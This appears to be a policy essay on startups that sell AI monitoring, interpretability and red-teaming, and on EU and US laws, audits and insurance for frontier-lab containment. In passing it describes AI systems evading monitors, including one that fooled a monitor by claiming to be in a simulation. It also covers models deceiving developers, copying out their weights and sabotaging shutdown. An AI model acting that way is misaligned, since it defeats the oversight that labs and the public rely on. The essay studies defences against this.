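| Customers | Labs use the product on their own internal agents | Labs provide only publicity or attack data |
| Staff | Product engineers move to work for labs | Safety researchers move to enterprise features |
| Threat model | The company tests its product against models that try to evade it | Its tests cover only outsiders and accidents |
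| Publications | It keeps publishing on deception and loss of control | Such papers stop or become a smaller share |

Goodfire, Gray Swan and Apollo Research are three of the best-known companies to try this. Hobbhahn lists the first two as examples, and Apollo is his own company.

### Goodfire

Eric Ho came to AI safety from RippleMatch, a recruiting company he had co-founded that raised about $80 million and had roughly a tenth of the Fortune 500 as customers. In a forum post, probably from late 2023, he wrote that he had left the company because of catastrophic risk from AI, and he listed 11 ideas for companies that might reduce it. The ideas included testing by simulated attack, monitoring, and security agents that could help labs protect their model weights. He expected many such startups to begin with short-term problems and position themselves to work on long-term ones later.

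Ho also guessed that companies would eventually spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. Gartner's forecasts for 2026 imply a little over 4%, so he was roughly right, but very little of that money is for the risk that made him leave RippleMatch.

One of his ideas was software for interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. He thought it could help safety researchers and might also sell to companies that had to explain their models' decisions. He went on to start Goodfire, which makes such software, with Tom McGrath and Dan Balsam. Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024 and named reducing catastrophic risks as an aim in its announcement, which 01net carried as *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*.

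Goodfire raised another $50 million in April 2025. SV Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) lists Anthropic among the investors and quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in support of the field. In February 2026 Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The three rounds total $207 million, but Torrence's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* gives a total of $209 million, so Goodfire may have received a small investment that it did not announce.

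By then Goodfire was selling a platform for inspecting, changing and monitoring models. It named the Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic, Microsoft and Prima Mente as partners, and three of those four work on biology or medicine. Goodfire and Prima Mente identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining a model trained on biological data. Goodfire also halved the rate at which a language model made things up. The February announcement discusses alignment at length but no longer mentions catastrophic risk. A single announcement is weak evidence of a change of purpose, since founders choose their words partly for investors.

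The methods used in the biology partnerships may carry over to AI containment better than most enterprise products do, although the partnerships look like a departure from the startups' aim of reducing catastrophic risk. A tool that finds what a model has learned about the human body might also find what a model has learned about its monitors, which could be very useful to a lab. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written claim to be in a simulation. An examination of the model's internal workings might not depend on what the model wrote.

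Goodfire still does research that hospitals probably didn't commission. In October 2026, its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that individual neurons in language models are much easier to understand than most people in the field believed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample that size is only about four percentage points, so the result depends more on how he decides what counts as one meaning.

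Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that understanding most neurons is enough. A neuron that responds to pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with a seemingly unrelated neuron. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work important but the excitement excessive, and points out that the old and new percentages measure different things. Nanda's objection matters more for containment, because a lab needs to know that it hasn't missed even one hidden plan.

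Goodfire's recent publications are hard to sort into safety research and other work. Of three research posts from June 2026, one is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and the other two are about how models learn. Three posts are too few to estimate what share of its research is about safety, and most interpretability work would be useful both to a biologist and to someone looking for deception in a model.

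OpenAI's agreement in November to let Goodfire's researchers examine its models during training is the best evidence of commercial demand for containment. But Goodfire has published no revenue figures, and it has raised more than $200 million, enough to pay for years of research without any revenue. Its investors are funding that research now in the hope of later sales. If they want Goodfire to earn a tenth of its valuation each year, it will need $125 million a year, and the labs may not supply most of that.

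### Gray Swan

Gray Swan is a less clear example of this group. Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson started it out of Carnegie Mellon University, where they had spent years studying how AI systems fail under attack. Its stated mission is to help the world use AI safely and securely, which is broader than reducing catastrophic risk. The founders' earlier research included some work on catastrophic risk, though, such as a benchmark of models' knowledge about weapons of mass destruction.

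*Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026) announced a $40 million funding round led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona. Gray Swan had at least one earlier investor but does not say how much it raised before this round. It has more than 20 customers, both labs and enterprises, but does not say how many are labs or how much each group pays.

Gray Swan sells Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour by models and agents, and Shade, which attacks a customer's AI system to find its weaknesses. It also runs Arena, a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people attack AI models. The competition has produced over a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train both products. Lakera did much the same with its Gandalf game, but Gray Swan has closer ties to the labs. NIST published a paper with Gray Swan, Britain's AI Security Institute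 and several labs, based on one of these competitions.

Some of the announcement's claims are overstated. The headline refers to every major frontier lab, but the text names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google DeepMind sponsored one of the competitions, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, but that does not necessarily make it a customer. Link also writes that no other AI security company has the same level of access and trust across the leading labs. But Irregular was working for four of them by 2026, though they may have come to trust it less since then.

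The claim that 11 recent system cards cite Gray Swan is easier for an outsider to check. It suggests that labs use Gray Swan's tests when they decide whether a model is ready for release. These tests mostly measure whether outsiders can manipulate a model, so a model can pass them all without its lab knowing whether the lab's own agents would start a rogue deployment.

Gray Swan's publications show a similar emphasis. Its *Frontier Research That Has Defined the AI Security Field* lists seven papers from June 2024 to March 2026. One introduces a test for models that reason deceptively while giving harmless-looking answers. Another compares AI agents with professional hackers on a real network and reports that purpose-built agents could outperform 90% of the professionals. If both count as work on highly capable or deceptive models, they make up 29% of the list.

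The same list has six papers from the year before that. Three of them, or 50%, could count: the weapons benchmark, a method for reading and steering what goes on inside a model, and a study of models that trade ethical behaviour for rewards. But these were largely academic papers with many authors from other institutions, and reclassifying a single paper changes either year's share by at least 14 percentage points. Interests may have narrowed, but these numbers do not establish that.

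Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. This could help his research influence the lab's containment decisions faster than any sale would. It also means that a co-founder of Gray Swan has duties to one of the labs the company tests.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research began as a nonprofit in 2023 and studies scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to do what its developer wants. Its early work was closer to containment than that of the other two organisations. On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. It said that demand for its research and tests was growing and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it.

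The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round, and Ralston's SAIF also took part. Apollo did not disclose the amount. Philanthropists still pay for part of its research and its work on governance, so sales do not yet cover all the work Apollo does for the public.

To avoid drifting from its mission, Apollo set up a separate product team and gave one of three board seats to a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. A second mission director will join when the board grows to six seats. The other directors could outvote the mission directors by simple majority at either board size, so the arrangement mainly guarantees that someone on the board will object if the company drifts.

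Legal status as a public benefit corporation guarantees less. A founder of Fulcrum Research, which also has that status, wrote in response to Hobbhahn that no early investor had seemed to care about it. If investors don't mind the status, founders can adopt it easily, so it is not strong evidence of commitment.

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents, scores each action and blocks dangerous ones before they run. Apollo launched it in February and promised, in Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), to end the choice between productivity and safety. People who worry about faster deployment have this kind of promise in mind. The company has since made a version free to anyone, and it invites teams that want to run Watcher on their own machines to get in touch. It says Watcher monitors trillions of tokens a month at growing AI companies and multinational enterprises. Some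 of that use may be free, so the volume does not show how much anyone pays.

Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* advertises protection against leaked secrets, deleted infrastructure and code pushed to a public site by mistake. These are losses to the customer, and several of the six runtime-security startups sell protection against similar ones. In *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, a notice aimed at people interested in AI safety, the company says Watcher also tries to catch deception and attempts to undermine oversight. If both descriptions are accurate, a customer who buys Watcher to stop leaks is also paying for a monitor that looks for scheming.

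Published results would be more persuasive than either description. Apollo says it has tested Watcher extensively against its own collections of recorded behaviour, but, as Nasr and colleagues found with filters, such tests are weak evidence of performance against attackers who adapt. Apollo has already run this harder kind of test on other companies' monitors. In pilots during 2026, it attacked Anthropic's auto mode and the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, and it found vulnerabilities in the reviewer that it is helping OpenAI fix, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*. Publishing the results of the same kind of attack on Watcher would show how well it holds up against deception.

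The pilots are a good sign because people who build monitors for companies used their knowledge to find weaknesses in supervisors that labs built, and labs can use such supervisors on their own agents. Apollo then decided to move from attacking monitors from outside the labs to working inside them, as it agreed to do at OpenAI in November. It has not said what, if anything, the labs paid for the pilots.

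Apollo's public research has barely narrowed. Apart quoted an early Apollo plan to build tests for deception and other misaligned behaviour. In autumn 2026 Apollo's home page featured nine pieces of work. All six on science and governance concern misaligned or highly capable models, and two of the three on monitoring are the pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI. The home page may not reflect all of Apollo's work, because the company chooses what to feature and product engineers rarely write papers.

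The product plan could still change this balance. Apollo Research's *Apollo's product vision* (2026) starts with coding agents, then moves to teams of agents and eventually whole companies of them. Apollo intends to sell first to companies at the frontier of AI agents and then adapt its tools for a broader market. This resembles Hobbhahn's example of a startup that outgrows the labs, except that he explains why the work would carry over. Outsiders would need to know how many people work on research and on the product each year to check his explanation, and Apollo doesn't publish those numbers.

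### Where the people and the money come from

A startup adds to work on catastrophic risk only if it does more of that work than its employees would have done elsewhere. Let f be the share of its staff who would otherwise be at a lab or nonprofit, r the share of their time they would have spent there on catastrophic risk, and s the share of the startup's own work that goes to catastrophic risk. If everyone's work is equally valuable and nobody else would have done any of it, the startup adds something when

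s > f × r.

For example, a startup might have 50 employees, 20 of whom would otherwise work at labs or nonprofits and spend three quarters of their time on catastrophic risk. Those 20 would have done the work of 15 full-time people, so the startup has to devote 30% of its effort to the same problem to make up for the loss. If 40 of the 50 would otherwise have worked in such jobs, it would have to devote 60%.

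The old employer may hire a replacement, which lowers the threshold. But the threshold can also be too low, because a nonprofit that loses its only expert on a subject may never find another.

Goodfire has both kinds of employee. Ho and Balsam came from recruiting software and probably would not otherwise have worked on interpretability. But McGrath had founded the interpretability team at DeepMind, and Goodfire says that others left nonprofits they had started. Cammarata's case is less clear, because he had already left OpenAI when he praised Goodfire in its 2024 announcement.

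Nearly all of Apollo's researchers were already doing this work before the change, so f is close to one for them. Apollo therefore adds to the field through the new people and money it attracts, but it would reduce the field's research if the product took up these researchers' time.

People with lab experience also start security companies without a mission to reduce catastrophic risk, such as RunSybil. Ari Herbert-Voss, whom OpenAI hired in 2019 as its first security researcher, founded it with Vlad Ionescu, who had led teams at Meta that tested systems by attacking them. Fortune's *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil founded by OpenAI's first security hire* (2026) reports that the company raised $40 million. RunSybil continuously tests customers' software, and Herbert-Voss promises to satisfy their auditors, regulators and compliance teams. These services are useful, but they apply rare knowledge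 of frontier systems to ordinary software.

The money these startups raise is more clearly new to the field. Venture firms like Lightspeed and B Capital would be very unlikely to give nonprofits the $207 million that Goodfire raised. But these investors expect a return, and Apollo still competes with nonprofits for grants.

Incubators have some influence on what kind of organisation people start. Luthien, an AI safety nonprofit, decided to become a public benefit corporation after joining Seldon Lab, a programme that accepts only for-profit companies. Luthien also complained that grants came too slowly while companies were quickly adopting coding agents. It may well be right about the speed, but Seldon Lab required it to choose a legal form before it could learn whether its work would sell.

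Hobbhahn proposes the opposite order. A funder would pay for six months in which researchers find out whether their work could become a product. If it could, they would start a company and the funding would become an investment; otherwise it would become a donation to a nonprofit. A researcher whose best idea has only five possible customers could report that without losing her funding. He says Seldon Lab, Catalyze Impact and programmes at Entrepreneur First and 50Y come close to this arrangement.

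### The startups that are hard to find

Goodfire, Gray Swan and Apollo survived long enough to attract investors and reporters. Startups that tried to sell containment and ran out of money are much harder to find, because private companies seldom explain publicly why they closed. Judging only from the survivors makes such businesses look safer than they are. Ho himself warned that any venture-backed company has a fairly low chance of success.

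Counting only surviving startups may also make drift look more common than it is. For example, 100 startups might be founded to reduce catastrophic risk, with half continuing to work for labs and half turning to enterprises. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second survive, five survivors will have kept to the mission and 20 will have drifted. So 80% of the survivors will have drifted, compared with half of all the startups. The 45 that kept working for labs but failed are a worse outcome for containment than drift, because they stopped working on it altogether.

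A fairer test would start with a list made before the outcomes were known. Apart's essay contains a short one, which names Apollo, Lakera and Straumli as examples of companies that make deployed AI safer. Apollo has since become a company with a product, and Lakera belongs to Check Point. Straumli offered to audit AI systems before launch, and the fate of its staff and methods is as relevant as Goodfire's valuation.

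## Laws, audits and insurance that create buyers

A lab deciding what to spend on containment considers only its own losses. A government can add to those losses by fining the lab, or it can order the lab to buy protection. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on highly capable models. The American laws mostly require labs to publish plans and report accidents, which costs far less than containing a model.

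| Instrument | Status | Who has to act | What they have to buy or do | From | Containment or paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | Makers of models with systemic risk | Secure the model and its infrastructure | August 2025 | Containment |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Labs with revenue above $500 million | Hire an independent auditor every year | January 2028 | Paperwork about containment |
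| New York RAISE Act | Law | Mainly the same labs | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | January 2027 | Paperwork |
| California SB 813 | Law | State agency only | Set criteria for optional assessments | By January 2028 | Depends on the assessor |
| California AB 1405 | Law | AI auditors | Register with the state | January 2029 | Paperwork |
| White House accord | Promise | Companies that signed | Use internal and external auditors | September 2026 | Depends on the auditor |
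| Embedded evaluators | Promise, partly under contract | Anthropic and OpenAI | Admit outsiders to check their safeguards | Autumn 2026 | Checks on containment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Largest commercial developers | Keep the ability to shut models down | Not passed | Containment |

### Europe's duty to secure the model

The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could do serious harm across the EU. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The makers of such models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). Publishing a document doesn't meet that duty. Recital 115, an explanatory passage of the Act, mentions model leaks and theft among the threats to consider.

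The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine labs for breaching it since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, enough to justify a good deal of security work.

The Act also requires these companies to attack their own models to find weaknesses, but the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows them to do so "through internal or independent external testing". A lab with good engineers can do nearly all of the required work itself, as OpenAI mostly did after the Hugging Face break-in.

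Labs may show that they comply by following a code of practice, and the one published in July 2025 is more specific than the law. A company that signs its safety and security chapter agrees to define which attackers it intends to stop, encrypt its model weights and limit access to them, and guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself out. In most cases it must also bring in independent evaluators to assess systemic risks, which is the clearest opening here for a startup. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

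The effect of Article 55 depends on what the Commission accepts as "adequate". If it accepts about SL3, where the Financial Times' sources placed OpenAI and Anthropic, little will change at either company. If it expects a lab to withstand most operations by foreign states, both will have to spend heavily. The Commission can demand documents from a lab and examine its models, but it has had those powers for only a few months, and there is little public evidence yet of what its requests have uncovered.

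The Act may also fail to cover some of the models that most need containing. It applies to models that companies place on the European market, so a model used only for a lab's internal work may fall outside it. The SL5 draft focuses on such models, the automated researchers that a lab may never sell.

### An annual audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, explicitly covers internal use of AI models. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Among other things, the bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the framework to address "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights"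 and the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" while the lab uses it internally. These two requirements cover theft, self-exfiltration and rogue deployments.

The same developers must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate in the United States. The auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and examines the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

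But the auditor mostly measures the lab against a plan that the lab wrote. One lab might promise to monitor its internal agents "appropriately", while another promises to record 95% of their actions and keep the logs for a year. An auditor can test the second promise and may find that the real figure is 80%. The first lab could monitor half as much and still pass. Since Illinois can fine a lab for breaking its own framework, a careful lawyer would prefer the vaguer promise.

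The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. Taking Gordon and Loeb's 37% as a rough guide again, a lab that would otherwise certainly pay $3 million has reason to spend about $1.1 million to avoid it. That might pay for an audit, but not for an isolated building for the weights. Bad publicity from a critical report could matter more than the fine.

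Labs also have to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but the definition leaves out much of what containment is meant to prevent. Theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so if a foreign state copied a lab's best model, the lab would have nothing to report under that clause until somebody got hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified as a loss of control either, because it injured nobody. It might have qualified under a separate clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, though lawyers could dispute whether it "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

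Some of the companies best able to judge a lab's containment may be unable to audit it. The Illinois law bars a lab from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, so it can't hire Goodfire as its auditor while it holds that stake. People would question Gray Swan's independence if it audited OpenAI, because one of its founders sits on OpenAI's board. These restrictions are sensible, but there are so few labs and specialists that they exclude a noticeable share of the candidates.

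### Lighter rules in New York and California

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Latham & Watkins' comparison. Neither it nor California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires an audit. Both require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but a lab can comply by describing whatever arrangement it already has.

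In September 2026 California passed two more laws, both about auditors. SB 813 orders a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone to hire a verifier.

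A lab may still want an audit in case somebody sues it. If an AI system causes harm, an audit to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Suppose a lab expects a $500 million lawsuit and thinks a favorable audit would lower its chance of losing by two percentage points. The audit is then worth $10 million, far more than the Illinois fines. A damaging audit would also be relevant, so the lab has a reason to pick a verifier it expects to give a favorable one.

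Under AB 1405, nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct a covered AI audit" from January 2029 without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. The definition covers much more than frontier models, so many registered auditors may never work for a lab.

The law also bars auditors from evaluating their own work. A startup that builds the software monitoring a lab's agents can't audit that software, and someone who helped run the monitoring at the lab has to wait a year before auditing it. Startups would therefore have to choose between selling protection to a lab and auditing it. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules automatically satisfy the law's standards for reports and independence, which gives accounting firms an advantage over specialists in AI security.

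### The accord and the evaluators inside the labs

The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment and political trouble but not a fine.

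In the same month, Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access to its staff and systems, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors and Anthropic's with METR are firmer than a promise, but the known terms last only weeks or months, and either lab could legally decline to renew.

An embedded evaluator can learn things that would never appear in a published framework. METR found a gap in Anthropic's monitoring of subagents this way. A few weeks of such access may do more for containment than a yearly report on whether a lab followed its own plan, but it creates less of a market as long as nonprofits do much of the work.

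Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, labs that voluntarily give auditors access will need to give them more for oversight to keep up, and will find it easiest to refuse when they are busiest.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In early December, AP described new limits on AI mainly as an opportunity for the next Congress.

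The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists the abilities a developer would have to maintain, including refusing new requests, cutting off users, reducing a model's computing power and shutting it down completely. The Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after certain incidents, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. The developer would carry out the order itself, and officials could inspect its premises and records to check that it had complied.

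A developer that broke the bill's rules could pay up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Two days at the lower maximum would exceed Illinois's highest fine. OpenAI has already built much of what the bill requires with Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs. Other labs might have to build similar systems, and an outside company could supply parts of them, though they would not stop a stolen copy of a model.

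The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in started in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it.

The FRONTIER Act, a competing federal proposal, could shrink the market for audits before it develops. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits. One of its sponsors has since published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, but no bill text had followed by late November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in frontier AI bills in both parties and predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain. A founder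 who hires auditors in 2027 to prepare for Illinois's requirements therefore risks Congress making those auditors unnecessary.

### What an insurer can price

Insurance can lead a company to pay for safety even when nobody requires it. An insurer charges roughly the loss it expects, plus its costs and profit. For the company in the earlier example, which expects to lose $2 million to a data leak, an insurer that adds 30% would charge $2.6 million. A monitor that halves the risk would also halve the premium, so the company would save money if the monitor cost less than $1.3 million a year. The company doesn't have to estimate the risk itself, because the insurer does that and loses money if it is wrong.

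The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) applies this idea to AI agents. Its founders include people who worked at Anthropic and METR, and it launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025. A company that sells an agent has an auditor test the agent against the standard, receives a certificate it can show customers, and can buy insurance against the agent's failures.

AIUC-1 groups risks under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Most of these cover losses that a business or its customers would notice, such as leaked records, invented answers or an agent taking an action it shouldn't. The exception is society, which covers people using AI for cyberattacks or to make weapons of mass destruction. Stolen weights and rogue deployments have no heading of their own. The requirements on agents' access to tools would be useful inside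 a lab for the same reasons as the runtime products described earlier, but the buyers are companies that sell agents to other companies.

Three features of insurance make it much less useful for containment. The first is the policy limit. The lab in the earlier example has a 0.1% yearly risk of a disaster costing $50 billion. If it buys a policy that pays at most $100 million, the insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year for that disaster. Even if the lab perfected its containment, the insurer would have little reason to cut the premium by more than about $130,000, although the public would be spared an expected $50 million in harm a year.

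Since 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its members to exclude some large state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. This protects insurers from losses they can't afford, but it also removes any reason for them to ask how well a lab would resist a foreign intelligence service, which is the kind of attacker the SL5 draft plans for.

Finally, some losses are too large and too rare for an insurer to spread across its customers. If 1,000 companies each run an independent 10% annual risk of a $20 million leak, an insurer can expect about 100 leaks a year and will seldom see fewer than 80 or more than 120, so it can set premiums with some confidence. If it insures five labs like the one above without a limit, it needs to collect about $250 million a year to cover the expected loss, and the first disaster will come after 200 years on average. If the disaster comes in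 the tenth year, the insurer will have collected $2.5 billion and will owe $50 billion. It also has no past disasters to check the 0.1% estimate against.

None of the laws described here requires labs to carry insurance. A government that did require it would probably also have to decide who pays for losses above the policy limit. The United States did this for nuclear power. Operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool, and federal law caps what they owe beyond that.

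### A containment industry or a cheap certificate

Supporters of compulsory audits expect supply to follow demand. Citizen Portal reports that at a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, argued that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois requirements to limit the number of qualified auditors considerably in the short term, because ordinary auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits or the required independence. The firm advises labs to start looking for auditors now. Such a shortage usually attracts new companies.

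The market would be small, but it could matter to the field. Suppose seven labs are large enough to need an audit and each pays $5 million a year. The $35 million total would be little more than 1% of what Gartner expects customers to spend on securing AI in 2026. At the $300,000 per person assumed earlier for Irregular, it would pay for about 115 people, more than twice Irregular's current staff. If most of them tested weight security and internal monitoring, the law would do more for containment than all the spending by banks and retailers.

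The opposite fear is that labs will buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, warned about the kill-switch bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He expects companies to meet the "lowest common denominator" such rules create and stop there, instead of competing on safety. He assumes that they would otherwise compete, which is doubtful because Irregular lost none of its lab customers after its tests reached real companies. But he may be right that a weak rule gives a lab an excuse to do no more. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to AB 1405 partly because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay, but auditors do lack an agreed test for containment.

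The Illinois law bans payments that depend on the audit's result, but it doesn't stop a lab from replacing an auditor who was too critical. An auditor that hopes to keep a contract worth $5 million a year for ten years could lose $50 million, while the lab's first fine would be at most $1 million. An honest report could therefore cost the auditor far more than it costs the lab. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the report and the lab to publish it makes a careless audit riskier, though redactions may hide the security details that outsiders most want to check.

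The pessimists are probably right about the first few years, when auditors will mostly compare documents with other documents until they have something to measure. Better standards could change this, because Illinois requires each framework to describe how the lab incorporates national and international standards. If NIST's draft on data centres or the SL5 draft became an accepted standard, a lab that adopted it would be promising specific measures that an auditor could check.

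No lab has to undergo an Illinois audit before 2028, so the closest evidence comes from voluntary work. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses at OpenAI because they examined the defences themselves, whereas labs that bought test results from Irregular missed Irregular's open internet connection for months. Illinois entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work. Which kind of company wins the contracts may depend on whether that lets auditors attack a lab's monitors or only read about them.
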